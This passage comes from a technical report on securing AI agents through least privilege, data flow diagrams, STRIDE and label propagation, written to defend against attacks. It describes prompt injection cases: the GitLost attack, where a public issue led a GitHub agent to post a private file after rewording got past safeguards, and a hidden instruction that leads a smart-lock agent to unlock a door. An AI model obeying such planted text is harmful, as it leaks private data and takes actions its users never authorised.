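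E(x) = all of D(x), plus D(y) for every y that x can reach by following arrows

Suppose the assistant's service account can open a shared folder of spreadsheets, and the following is true:

1. One spreadsheet contains the password for the reporting account.
2. The reporting account can read the settings of the nightly backup job, which include the backup account's key.
3. The backup account can read a copy of every company database, including payroll.

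The path runs from the sales assistant to the reporting account, then to the backup account, and then to payroll. Nobody gave the assistant access to payroll, and the people who set up each step probably had a sensible reason. A reviewer who looked only at the assistant's direct permissions would find nothing wrong. Removing any one step breaks the path, and the easiest fix here is to delete the password from the spreadsheet and then change the password in case someone has a copy.

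This graph differs from a network map, where an arrow means only that one machine can send packets to another. The assistant's server can connect to the mail server without having the right to read the managing director's mail. Conversely, a firewall may block the assistant's server from a cloud backup store, but a thief with the backup key can still access the store from home.

An attacker needs both a credential and a route at every step. If the firewall let only the backup server connect to the backup store, the stolen key would be useless from any other machine. Dunagan and colleagues accept that segmentation sometimes stops an attack like this but consider it unsafe to rely on, because an attacker with administrator rights on a machine usually has many ways to exploit that machine.

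### What Heat-ray found

Heat-ray was an early attempt to measure these paths across a whole organisation. In a typical example, an attacker takes over Alice's desktop computer and can act as Alice. She belongs to a project group with administrator rights on a test machine, so the attacker can take over that machine too. If other people have logged in there, the attacker can use their identities to take over more machines. Dunagan and colleagues call this an *identity snowball attack*.

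A study of one large organisation, with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, used login records from eight and a half days in March 2007. It sampled 1,000 machines where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 others.

Heat-ray looked for the arrows whose removal would cut off the most machines. It proposed them to an administrator, who accepted or rejected each one. It then used those answers to make better proposals in the next round. The administrator accepted 78 changes in the first round, which reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, 41 remained. Finding all these changes took less than three hours.

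The researchers also tried simpler rules, such as removing administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines, and restricting powerful accounts to one machine each. Even combined, these rules left more than 240 dangerous starting points. The rules look only at single accounts or groups, but an arrow's importance depends on what it leads to.

These numbers come from calculations on the graph, not from attacks. They are nearly twenty years old and describe a single organisation, so 98% isn't a good estimate for any company today. But the large effect of the first 78 changes suggests that a company can fix much of the problem without reviewing every permission.

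Credentials matter just as much for AI agents. *GitInject* (2026) tested agents from four AI providers in automated software pipelines and found all four vulnerable to at least one attack in their default configuration. The worst attacks exploited the location where a standard setup step stored credentials.

### A public issue and a private file

GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature lets a company run an AI agent whenever something happens in a *repository*, a project's files and their history. In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on this feature called GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* quotes Noma's description of a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including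 private ones.

The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from sales leadership and asked for a file from a private repository. The agent posted the file's contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. According to Noma, an attacker needed "no coding skills, access, or credentials".

The intersection rule would have blocked the call. An agent that answers an issue in a public repository usually needs to read only that repository, so the task's grant would not have covered the private file. The person who asked might also have had no right to read it. The workflow checked neither the task's grant nor the person's rights, and used whatever access its own credential gave it.

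mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the permissions declared in the workflow's file covered only its own repository. The wider access came from a token that the researchers had set up separately. Anyone who reviewed only the declared permissions would have thought the agent couldn't reach the private file.

Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub, because the researchers had created a token with broad access and given it to an agent that strangers could write to. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the workflow as misconfigured. Blaming the configuration seems fair. But one token for the whole organisation is convenient, so other companies have probably set up agents this way by accident, and they need to find them whoever is at fault.

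GitHub warns against giving one agent access to private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. In May 2025, Willison had applied the same test in *GitHub MCP Exploited* to an earlier attack on GitHub's MCP server, which also began with a malicious public issue. Microsoft (2026) is stricter and advises treating any AI workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also access secrets, read files or communicate externally.

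Microsoft's version is better for a design review because an agent that lacks one of these abilities may be able to gain it from a stored credential. Neither version mentions destructive actions, and the sales assistant could damage the customer database without private data or an outbound channel. A reviewer should add the ability to change or delete things to either list.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes two settings that can break up the combination. One lists the repositories an agent can reach. The other sets a minimum trust level for what it reads, for example only content from the project's own members. The trust setting would be a poor choice for a workflow meant to answer strangers, because it would hide their questions. Limiting the repositories would have prevented this leak while still letting the workflow answer questions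 about its own project.

### How many agents have too much access

Good measurements of AI systems' privileges are scarce. daily.dev's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* summarizes a report by Noma, which found that 76% of the MCP servers it analysed in company deployments had high-risk capabilities. It also found that 60% of the servers and 60% of the "skills" that guide agents' reasoning could make irreversible changes. These figures are second-hand, and Noma, as a security vendor, has a commercial interest in them.

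They also measure what the tools can do, which isn't the same as excess privilege. A payment tool is high-risk in any company, even one that needs it to pay suppliers. To measure excess, a company would have to compare what each agent can do with what its tasks require. It can get a rough answer from its logs. If the sales assistant has used only four of its 12 tools in the past three months, the other eight need a justification, although one may be for a job that comes up once a year.

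### Rules about paths between tools

Even when nobody can specify exactly which permissions to grant, a company can still forbid dangerous sequences of actions. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to do this. It is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which every program is subject to fixed rules it can't change.

They designed it for five kinds of attack: a malicious user's own request, hostile text in a tool's result, hostile text in a retrieved document, a harmful message from one agent to another, and harmful tool calls by an unverified third-party agent. SEAgent isolates users from each other to deal with the malicious user. For the other four, it works like this:

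1. Before the system runs, someone labels each tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels include whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are personal or come from an unverified source.
2. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has travelled.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

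One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write if information from an unverified outside tool led to it, through any number of steps. In the sales assistant, this rule would block a change to a customer record that resulted from a stranger's email. A related rule blocks outgoing email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Hostile text in retrieved documents worked about 50% to 80% of the time without protection, depending on the kind of harm, and SEAgent blocked all of it. The rule checks added only a few milliseconds.

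The evidence on how much SEAgent interferes with useful work is weaker. In a set of everyday tasks that needed one or more tools, it raised two false alarms. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which seems a bad idea because anyone can edit it. Asking the user would be safer.

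A separate test added SEAgent's memory component, which selects what the agent keeps from earlier in a conversation. In two-tool tasks, SEAgent then got 50.00% of the tool calls right, compared with 74.39% for an unprotected agent. The gap was smaller over all tasks, at 68.29% against 72.97%. In the test with several cooperating agents, the researchers left out the labels and rules, so those results don't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block. This matters for a sales team, for example, because customers often write in to ask for changes to their records, and the rules could block those changes.

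SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying by default, as Scarfone and Hoffman did for firewalls. If the company adds a tool that issues refunds and the labels or rules don't cover it properly, SEAgent will let it run. The intersection rule would block it until someone added it to a grant. Path rules therefore work best as an extra restriction on calls that the intersection rule has already allowed.

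### Containing a compromised agent

Some companies use one AI agent to review another's work. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer is compromised. In the pipeline, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out. A simple program called the Supervisor passes the work along.

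The main attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged its approvals. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe action. The defence added two checks at the Executor. Each approval needed a signed token, valid only once and for one task, and a separate policy had to permit the action on the resource involved. With both checks on, no unsafe action ran, although the Validator was still compromised in every trial.

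Safin and colleagues also tested each check separately against an attacker who had the secret key for signing tokens. The policy alone stopped every attack, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign anything. A signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether the action was permissible. Signed tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, but the study didn't test that.

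The result is partly true by design. The researchers built the compromise in, and their main policy used the same safe and unsafe labels they used to score the trials. They got the same result with a policy written without those labels, but the same group wrote that policy, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. They also used only one model. The study is therefore better as a demonstration than as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. Its lesson should hold more widely, since a policy that never reads the attacker's text can't be misled by it.

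In a second attack, a retrieved document contained a fake approval. No unsafe action ran, even with the Executor's checks switched off, because the Validator treated the fake approval as a warning sign. But the Validator also rejected 49.1% of the safe tasks. Adding another model to remove the fake approvals before they reached the Validator reduced that to 7.4%. Safin and colleagues don't count this filter as a security control, and the fakes were easy to spot.

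### Passing work to a sub-agent

An assistant may split a task and give the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent should get only the part of the grant that its own share of the work needs:

allowed actions for a sub-agent = U ∩ (the sub-agent's ceiling) ∩ (its part of T)

Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to send Northgate its order total. The task's grant covers reading Northgate's record and sending one message to Northgate's registered contact. The assistant gives a lookup agent permission to read the record and a mail agent permission to send the message. If a note in the record contains an instruction to mail the figures elsewhere, the lookup agent can't follow it because it has no permission to send anything, and the mail agent can write only to Northgate.

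The mail agent is allowed to send mail and the lookup agent isn't. This is fine, because specialised agents would be useless if each had only the abilities of the agent that called it. The danger is that one agent gets another to use an ability the task doesn't require.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart home. A user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent can't operate the lock, but it sends the request to all the other agents, and the smart lock agent opens the door. The lock agent is a confused deputy. Under the intersection rule, its call fails because the user asked for a web search, and the grant for that doesn't include unlocking doors.

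SEAgent instead blocks the call by tracking the request's path in a graph. The graph shows that the request began with an unverified agent, even though a trusted one passed it on, and a rule forbids that path. Ji and colleagues used a case study to show this defence working because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

Token exchange records the chain of agents but doesn't reduce their permissions, so the authorization server has to narrow them. When the lookup agent requests a token, the server should refuse any permission that the assistant's own grant doesn't include. These limits don't help if the mail agent also has a service account that can write to anyone, so the company has to remove such standing credentials from sub-agents. Permissions should also end with the task. If the salesperson cancels her request while the lookup agent is still running, the mail agent should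 no longer be able to send the message.

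## Marking identity, data and privilege on an architecture diagram

To apply its rules for identities, data and privileges, the company has to find every place in the system where one of the three changes. A data flow diagram can show those places, but the standard notation uses the same symbol for all three kinds of change.

### The five symbols

Microsoft's version of the diagram, described in Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), has five symbols:

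| Symbol | Drawn as | Meaning | In the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person or system outside the designers' control | The salesperson, the stranger |
| Process | Circle | Running code | The program that runs tool calls |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | Data at rest | The document index |
| Data flow | Arrow | Data moving between the other elements | A search request |
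| Trust boundary | Dotted line or box | A place where the two sides have different privileges | The step from model output to tool call |

Microsoft chose this notation because engineers learn it quickly and because many attacks on software involve moving data. A typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, not counting the boundaries.

A reviewer can start with a few circles and later split each into smaller processes, but should split an AI assistant early. If the company draws the whole sales assistant as one circle, the diagram shows the stranger's email going in and the sales figures coming out, but not what happens in between. Three processes are better: a context builder that gathers the text, the model, and a tool runner that executes the tool calls. All three can run on the same server.

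### What the notation leaves out

Sion and colleagues illustrate four shortcomings with their hospital example. In it, doctors send health data to the hospital's information system, which copies it to a cloud service. Outside services, such as patient portals, connect to the cloud service.

The notation lacks *security concepts*. It has no symbol for a control such as a login check. Its only security symbol is the trust boundary, which marks where components run in one part of the hospital diagram and a change of privilege in another.

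It also lacks a *data model*. The arrows from the doctor to the hospital system and from there to the cloud are both labelled "health data", but a reader can't tell whether they carry the same data or how sensitive it is. An arrow that carries a database query looks like any other, although the database will execute the query. This is a bigger problem for an AI assistant, because any text that reaches the model can act as an instruction.

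*Abstraction levels* are the layers of technology that an application depends on. Some arrows in the hospital diagram are labelled "encrypted", but the application relies on the layer below to do the encryption, using TLS, the standard encryption for network connections. The diagram doesn't show this dependency. If the lower layer exposes an API key, an attacker may be able to impersonate the cloud service to an outside service.

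Finally, the notation can't show *deployment*, meaning which machines run which processes. Designers use trust boundaries for this, which adds to the ambiguity.

Sion and colleagues want a new modelling language that covers all four, but they acknowledge that a richer language is harder to adopt. Without one, reviewers at best record the missing information in notes or with their own symbols, and at worst leave it known only to the people who attended the review.

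### A marking procedure

The procedure below adds a few annotations to the ordinary diagram. It combines Microsoft's diagrams and threat questions with the labels and permission sets from research on data and privilege. This combination is not an established standard.

1. Split each process until every part has one authority and one set of privileges.
2. For each element, record the authority it runs under, the data labels it may hold and what it can do. For a data store, the authority is whoever's permissions it checks.
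3. Label each flow with the confidentiality and integrity of its data.
4. Compare the two ends of each flow. Draw an identity boundary where the authority changes, a data boundary where the arriving data has a different label from the data already there, and a privilege boundary where the request gains new powers.
5. At each boundary, name the control that enforces it and the component that contains the control. If there isn't one, write "none".
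6. Ask the STRIDE questions, explained below, about each crossing.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. Authority and privileges therefore need separate records.

For part of the sales assistant, as the company first built it, the records look like this:

| Element | Authority | Label at the start of a task | What it can do |
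|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Her own account | Internal, Trusted | Read 950 documents, change customer records, send mail |
| Mailbox | Checks the service account | Confidential, Untrusted | Nothing by itself |
| Context builder | Service account | Internal, Trusted | Read mail and all 1,000 documents |
| Model | Service account | Same as the context builder | Write text |
| Tool runner | Service account | Internal, Trusted | Search all 1,000 documents, change customer records, send mail |

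Three of the flows between them cross boundaries:

| Flow | Its label | What changes | Boundary | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request, from the salesperson to the context builder | Internal, Trusted | Her account gives way to the service account, which can read 50 more documents | Identity and privilege | None |
| Stranger's email, from the mailbox to the context builder | Public, Untrusted | A Trusted context receives Untrusted text | Data | None |
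| Tool call, from the model to the tool runner | Internal, Untrusted | Untrusted text gains the power to search and send mail | Data and privilege | None |

The email is Public, but the tool call that follows it is Internal because the model has also read the salesperson's request.

The records should also include the most restrictive label each element may hold. For example, a tool that posts to the company's public website may hold only Public data. If an arrow brings it Confidential data, the reviewer can spot the design error without having to imagine an attack.

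It helps to draw each boundary as a short line across the arrow, marked I, D or P. A box around several elements suggests that they trust each other in every respect, which made the hospital diagram ambiguous. To keep the drawing readable, the rest of the record can go in a table beside it.

For step 5, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides three useful questions: what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. In the stranger's email example, the whole text of the message crosses the boundary, the agent then runs a search and sends mail, and no component stands in between. When a component does stand there, the reviewer knows which code to inspect.

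### STRIDE at a crossing

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. It works as a set of prompts, so that reviewers don't have to rely on inspiration. Applied to the sales assistant's tool call, the questions might be:

| Threat | Meaning | Question about a call to the mail tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another person or program | Can a stranger's text cause a call that appears to be the salesperson's? |
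| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Can anything change the recipient after the check? |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | Does the log show who asked for the message? |
| Information disclosure | Someone learns what they shouldn't | May the recipient read everything in the message? |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | Can one email set off thousands of calls? |
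| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they lack | Did the call come from words written by someone with no right to send it? |

The usual method goes through the diagram element by element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015) that each kind of element has its own subset of threats. External entities face spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes face all five of these threats, plus elevation of privilege.

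A crossing involves an arrow and both of its ends, so all six questions can apply. Starting with the crossings focuses the review on the most exposed flows, but the reviewer should still check the rest more briefly in case someone missed a boundary.

Prompt injection fits more than one threat category. Zhang and colleagues class it as tampering, but the stranger's email also lets the stranger, who has no access rights, use the salesperson's rights. The category makes little difference as long as the reviewer records the threat.

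STRIDE also has no category for accidental errors. A model that confuses two customers called Northgate can send one of them the other's prices without any attacker, so the reviewer needs to ask separately what happens if the model is wrong.

Shostack lists four responses to a threat, in order of preference: change the design, use a standard control, carefully build a special one, or accept the risk under the company's policy. For the mail tool, changing the design could mean limiting the assistant to writing drafts. Microsoft encouraged its teams to file threats as bugs, which is sensible because developers already have a routine for fixing bugs. Each "none" in the table of flows could be filed as a bug.

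### Three lists of an agent's boundaries

Several recent papers list the boundaries of an AI agent. A reviewer can check the diagram against these lists for missing boundaries.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) divides an agent into prompts, tools, data and context (the state that the agent keeps over a conversation). It requires a signature and a policy check at each.

Zhang and colleagues derived five boundaries from STRIDE and the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Each has a yes-or-no question:

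- Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions?
- Is this value safe to pass to a program that will execute it?
- Does this action stay within its permitted files, memory and other limits?
- Is this web request, log entry or error message safe to send out?
- May this caller use this function?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, list seven, including boundaries between one session and the next and between a company and its suppliers of tools. The three lists correspond roughly to identity, data and privilege as follows:

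| Type | Rajagopalan and Rao | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None of its own | Caller to function | User to agent |
| Data | Prompts, data, context | Text to prompt or memory; output to the outside | Outside content to agent; memory to future sessions |
| Privilege | Tools | Value to execution; action to resource | Planning to execution; agent to tool; running program to host machine |
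| Not clearly any of these | None | None | Supply chain to organisation |

Identity gets the least attention. Chen and colleagues' boundary between user and agent is mainly about ambiguous requests, so it only partly belongs in the identity row. Zhang and colleagues do check who is calling, but the salesperson would pass because she is allowed to use the assistant. She gets access to the pay files after that, when the assistant switches to the service account. Rajagopalan and Rao check identity at all four surfaces, so their list is more complete than it looks in the table.

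Rajagopalan and Rao say they have proved that their four surfaces are complete and that none is redundant. The proof assumes, among other things, that the enforcement code runs correctly, and it excludes attacks on the machine's memory. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this market. The list is a convenient summary, but a reviewer still has to check the host machine and where each tool came from.

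The list from Zhang and colleagues leaves out repudiation and most denial of service, because they were looking for faults visible in source code. It also excludes failures that depend on the model's judgement. These omissions suit a code audit, but a company reviewing its own assistant needs to cover all three. For instance, the sales assistant's log records only the service account, which is a repudiation problem.

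Chen and colleagues don't list a separate boundary for data leaving the company, which is the boundary the sales figures cross when they leak. They don't list one between two agents either, although their catalogue of failures includes one agent manipulating another. Their supply-chain boundary is a useful addition. The company can treat a new tool much like new data and mark its description Untrusted until someone has checked where the tool came from.

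They also found that, of 50 papers, 17 dealt with outside content reaching the agent and only two with the supply chain. Among 12 defences they compared, 11 controlled tool calls and none explicitly protected the agent's memory, the problem that MemLineage addresses. Research attention is a poor guide to where a particular assistant is weakest, and a reviewer who follows the literature will probably spend too little time on memory and on newly installed tools.

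### Assuming the model is hostile

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brauchler presents his "models as threat actors" method. The reviewer replaces every model on the diagram with an attacker and then works out what that attacker could do. This can save a lot of time that reviewers would otherwise waste debating whether a model would really obey a malicious email.

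As first built, the sales assistant let the attacker read all 1,000 documents, change any customer record and send mail to anyone. If the tool runner enforces a grant to read 30 unread messages, the attacker can only read those messages and write a false summary. The reviewer can compare the two cases to see how much the control limits the attacker, without estimating how often prompt injection succeeds.

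Brauchler combines this with *trust flow tracking*, which follows untrusted data through the system, and with a table of sources (anything the model reads) and sinks (anything that uses the model's output). Each cell records what an attacker who can write to that source could do through that sink. In EchoLeak, the source was incoming mail and the sink was the display that loaded images in Copilot's answers. A reviewer who had listed only tools as sinks would have missed the display, since showing an answer doesn't look like an action.

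He also argues that a model deserves exactly as much trust as its least trusted input. This covers only the integrity half of the rule for combining data, so the company also needs confidentiality labels.

For more precision, Brauchler suggests treating a model as hostile only when it receives untrusted data. That produces fewer findings, but it misses harm from the model's own errors. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records, it seems better to treat the model as hostile whatever data it receives.

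Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends first listing the assets to protect and the actions the system must never take, then mapping where untrusted data enters. Microsoft calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary", which is another reason to give the context builder its own circle. It also advises teams to study the system as it actually operates, because design documents often simplify it.

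Microsoft objects to ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. A fault that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. Even at one company, if 100 salespeople have assistants that each make 40 tool calls a day, the assistants will make a million calls in 250 working days, so such a fault would occur about once a year. Microsoft therefore uses impact to decide which risks come first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. A person can handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need an automatic control.

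The advice exaggerates how new its approach is. Microsoft's own method, as Shostack describes it, already included accepting some risks, contrary to the advice's claim that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can remove them completely.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much quicker test, which a team can apply before drawing anything. It uses three properties:

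- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with a fresh context, the agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

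The sales assistant has all three. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but that would exclude most customers. Removing B would take away the documents and customer records that make the assistant useful. The most practical choice is to restrict C by letting the assistant write to trusted recipients by itself but requiring the salesperson's approval to write to anyone else.

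An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening internal systems. Any malicious text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no direct way to send data out.

Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) objected that A and C can do harm without B. Suppose an agent reads comments from the public and can edit a company's website. A hostile comment could get it to publish false prices, even though it has no access to private data.

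One of the rule's designers replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. On that reading, the website counts as B, and an agent with only A and C can change only unimportant things, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also stopped labelling combinations of two properties "safe" in its diagram. The designer described the rule as a minimum standard.

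The reply answers most of the objection, but it makes the test slower because the team now has to decide which systems are sensitive. People could reasonably disagree about the website. Microsoft's list of assets and forbidden actions would help the team decide.

The rule also doesn't catch the sales assistant's first leak. When the salesperson asks about the northern region's bonus, no outsider's text is involved and the answer goes only to her screen. An assistant that could only search company documents would have just property B, so it would pass but still show her the pay file. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges and should supplement least privilege. A team can use the rule to reject a dangerous design early, but a design that passes still needs the full diagram.

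### How well people do this

Marked diagrams take time to make, and Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) tested whether they help in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. In the study, 24 master's students in Hamburg each analysed two similar applications, one with only the source code and a written description, and the other with an annotated data flow diagram as well. The diagram had notes on features such as encryption and login checks, and links to the relevant code.

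The six tasks included finding which service handled authorization and checking whether certain connections used encryption. The average score rose from 4.79 out of 9 without the diagram to 6.75 with it, an increase of 41%, and the tasks took about the same time. Scores improved most for listing a service's outgoing connections, where the average doubled.

The students also had to point to code that supported their answers. The diagram didn't help with this overall. Students averaged 2.71 out of 9 with it and 3.08 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Students who often used the links to the code scored about four times as high on evidence as those who used them less. But students chose whether to use the links, so the better students may have used them more. Even so, linking each record on a diagram to the setting or code that proves it seems worth the effort.

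The experiment was limited because the students were mostly beginners and looked for features of the system instead of threats to it. It also had no group with a plain diagram, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the annotations. Schneider and colleagues note that the diagrams had no way to show that a control was missing, which is why the marking procedure includes writing "none".

In the first two years of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked 41 master's students in ten teams to find threats to an online newspaper system using STRIDE. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of existing threats that the teams found, averaged only 0.36. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version with login and access controls and did slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

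Results varied widely around the averages. One team in the first two years found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Most students rated the steps as easy or moderately difficult, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

The participants were students working on a single system. The "existing" threats were only those in a published catalogue that two experts considered applicable, so the teams may have missed others that nobody counted. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) is part of later research comparing ways of applying the method.

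Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Scandariato and colleagues tested reviews of AI agents, so their results can't show how many boundaries a reviewer would find in the sales assistant, or whether marking identity, data and privilege would raise that number. But the low recall is a good reason not to treat a short list of findings as proof that a design is safe.

A company could have two teams mark the same diagram separately and then compare results. If each found 36% of the threats and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 59% (1 − 0.64²). In practice they would probably find fewer, because some threats are harder for any team to find. In the study, for example, the teams overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

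A program can compare the two ends of every arrow, so teams should concentrate on whether the records are true, for example by checking which account the index actually uses.

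## Checking the diagram by machine

A program that compares the two ends of each arrow relies on people to label every arrow correctly. Suppose a reviewer labels the arrow from the model to the mail tool "Internal", forgetting that the model can read a pay file earlier in the diagram. The program then compares the wrong label and reports no problem. It is safer for people to label only the original data and for the program to work out the other labels.

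### Label propagation

Engineers call this method *label propagation*. It has four steps:

1. Give each source of data a starting label, such as Confidential for a pay file. Every other flow starts with the lowest label, Public.
2. Give each process a rule that turns the labels of its inputs into the labels of its outputs.
3. Apply all the rules repeatedly until no label changes.
4. Test the constraints, such as "no Confidential data reaches an outside party".

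A small version of the sales assistant has three elements: a pay file, the language model and an outgoing mail tool. The model reads the pay file and writes a message. The mail tool sends it and returns a delivery report to the model's context. The report may quote the message, so it gets the message's label. The model's output gets the higher of the labels on its two inputs, the pay file and the report.

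| Flow | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay file to model | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Model to outgoing mail | Public | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Delivery report to model | Public | Public | Confidential | Confidential |

Each round uses the labels from the round before. Nothing changes in round 3, so the program stops and tests the constraint. Outgoing mail goes to outside parties and the flow into it is Confidential, so the program reports a violation.

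The procedure always ends, because these rules can only raise a label. With three levels, each flow's label can change at most twice, so a diagram with 40 flows allows at most 80 changes.

Integrity labels work the same way, except that they fall from Trusted to Untrusted. If the source is the stranger's email and the constraint is "no Untrusted text causes outgoing mail", the program reports a violation on the same arrow.

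### The language model's rule

The result depends heavily on the rule for the model. If the rule describes what the model should do, such as "messages to customers contain only the price list", the program would find no leak, even with a pay file in the context, because the rule already excludes one.

The model can draw on anything in its context, so its rule has to cover the worst case by giving every output the combined label of all inputs.

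This raises false alarms. The message "See you on Tuesday at three" becomes Confidential if the context included a pay file. The problem is worse on a diagram, because the label has to cover everything the model might read. The index contains pay files, so the arrow from the index to the model is Confidential even for searches that find only price lists. The program will flag every message to a customer, and people will soon ignore its warnings.

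Changing the design is a better fix than weakening the model's rule. If questions about prices go to a separate context that can search only published documents, the diagram has two model elements, and only one triggers the alarm. The designer can also draw an approval step or a fixed rule as a process that lowers the label. Reviewers should examine every such process closely, since one mistake there can hide a real leak.

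### SecDFD

In 2019, Tuma, Balliu and Scandariato, in *Flaws in Flows*, applied this idea to ordinary data flow diagrams. Their notation, the Security Data Flow Diagram or SecDFD, has two levels of confidentiality, high and low. The designer labels the original data and chooses one of four *contracts* for each process:

| Contract | Label of the output |
|---|---|
| Join | The highest label among the inputs |
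| Copy or forward | The label of the data it passes on |
| Encrypt or hash | Low |
| Decrypt | High for high data, low for low data |

A language model needs the join contract. The encryption contract is reasonable as long as outsiders don't have the key.

The designer also marks *attacker zones*, which are groups of elements where an attacker can read the data. In the sales assistant, outgoing mail would be in such a zone. The program reports any high data that reaches a zone. Under a stricter setting, it assumes the attacker can read data everywhere.

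SecDFD visits each element once, so the designer has to specify the order of events inside it. One example is an app that shows a user's friends on a map. If the designer lists sending the friends' locations before requesting them, the locations are sent with a low label. Applying the rules repeatedly until nothing changes would avoid that mistake.

Tuma and colleagues first ran the analysis on small programs with built-in flaws, and it found flaws in all of them. They then modelled four larger applications: the friend map, a hospital's patient records, an email client and a system for calls between browsers. In the friend map, the analysis found that code from an outside map provider could leak the locations. It raised no false alarms in any of the four.

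The researchers drew these diagrams themselves and acknowledge that their reporting may be subjective. They also didn't test whether ordinary designers find the notation easy to use. Checking these diagrams produced no false alarms, but checking a diagram of an AI assistant probably would, because one element joins nearly all the system's data.

### From Seifermann's analysis to xDECAF

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have developed a related analysis over several years. In *Detecting violations of access control and information flow policies*, Seifermann, Heinrich and colleagues (2021) wanted one diagram to support two kinds of check, both of which the sales assistant needs. Information flow checks follow a secret and anything derived from it. Access control checks compare who receives some data with who is permitted to read it.

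The researchers tried to model 15 cases and succeeded with 14, each with a planted fault. The analysis found violations in all 14, and every violation it reported came from the planted fault, so precision and recall were both perfect. This is a good result, but the designs were small and the faults were known, so a large system would be a harder test.

The analysis couldn't model one case, a banking app in which one customer must not see another's balance. The diagram represents all users of the same type as a single element, so the analysis can't tell two customers apart. It can distinguish a salesperson from a human resources manager by their roles, but it can't check that one salesperson's assistant never opens another salesperson's mailbox. The company would have to test that on the running system.

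The first version of the analysis was written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and failed on larger models even with 97 GB of memory. Schwickerath, Boltz and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Supported Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Confidentiality*, rewrote it in Java. Their example is an online shop that encrypts customers' addresses before storing them outside the EU. If a designer removes the encryption step, the analysis reports a violation.

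The old and new versions found the same 42 violations in eight case studies, with no false alarms. But 32 came from one case study and ten from another, so this is mainly evidence that the two versions behave alike. Boltz, Hahner and colleagues (2024), in *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security*, extended the program to accept ordinary data flow diagrams, but evaluated it only on models in a different design language, Palladio.

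Arp, Hüller and colleagues (2026), in *xDECAF*, describe the latest version, from July 2026. Both data and elements can have labels, such as a sensitivity level for a document and a role for a person. Each constraint consists of a source, a verb and a destination. The four verbs are "flows", "always flows", "never flows" and "not always flows". The sales assistant's two leaks need one constraint each:

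- Internal or Confidential data never flows to an element labelled Outside.
- Data with one set of permitted roles never flows to an element with another set of roles, where the two sets have nothing in common.

The first would catch the sales figures going to the stranger, and the second the pay file going to the salesperson.

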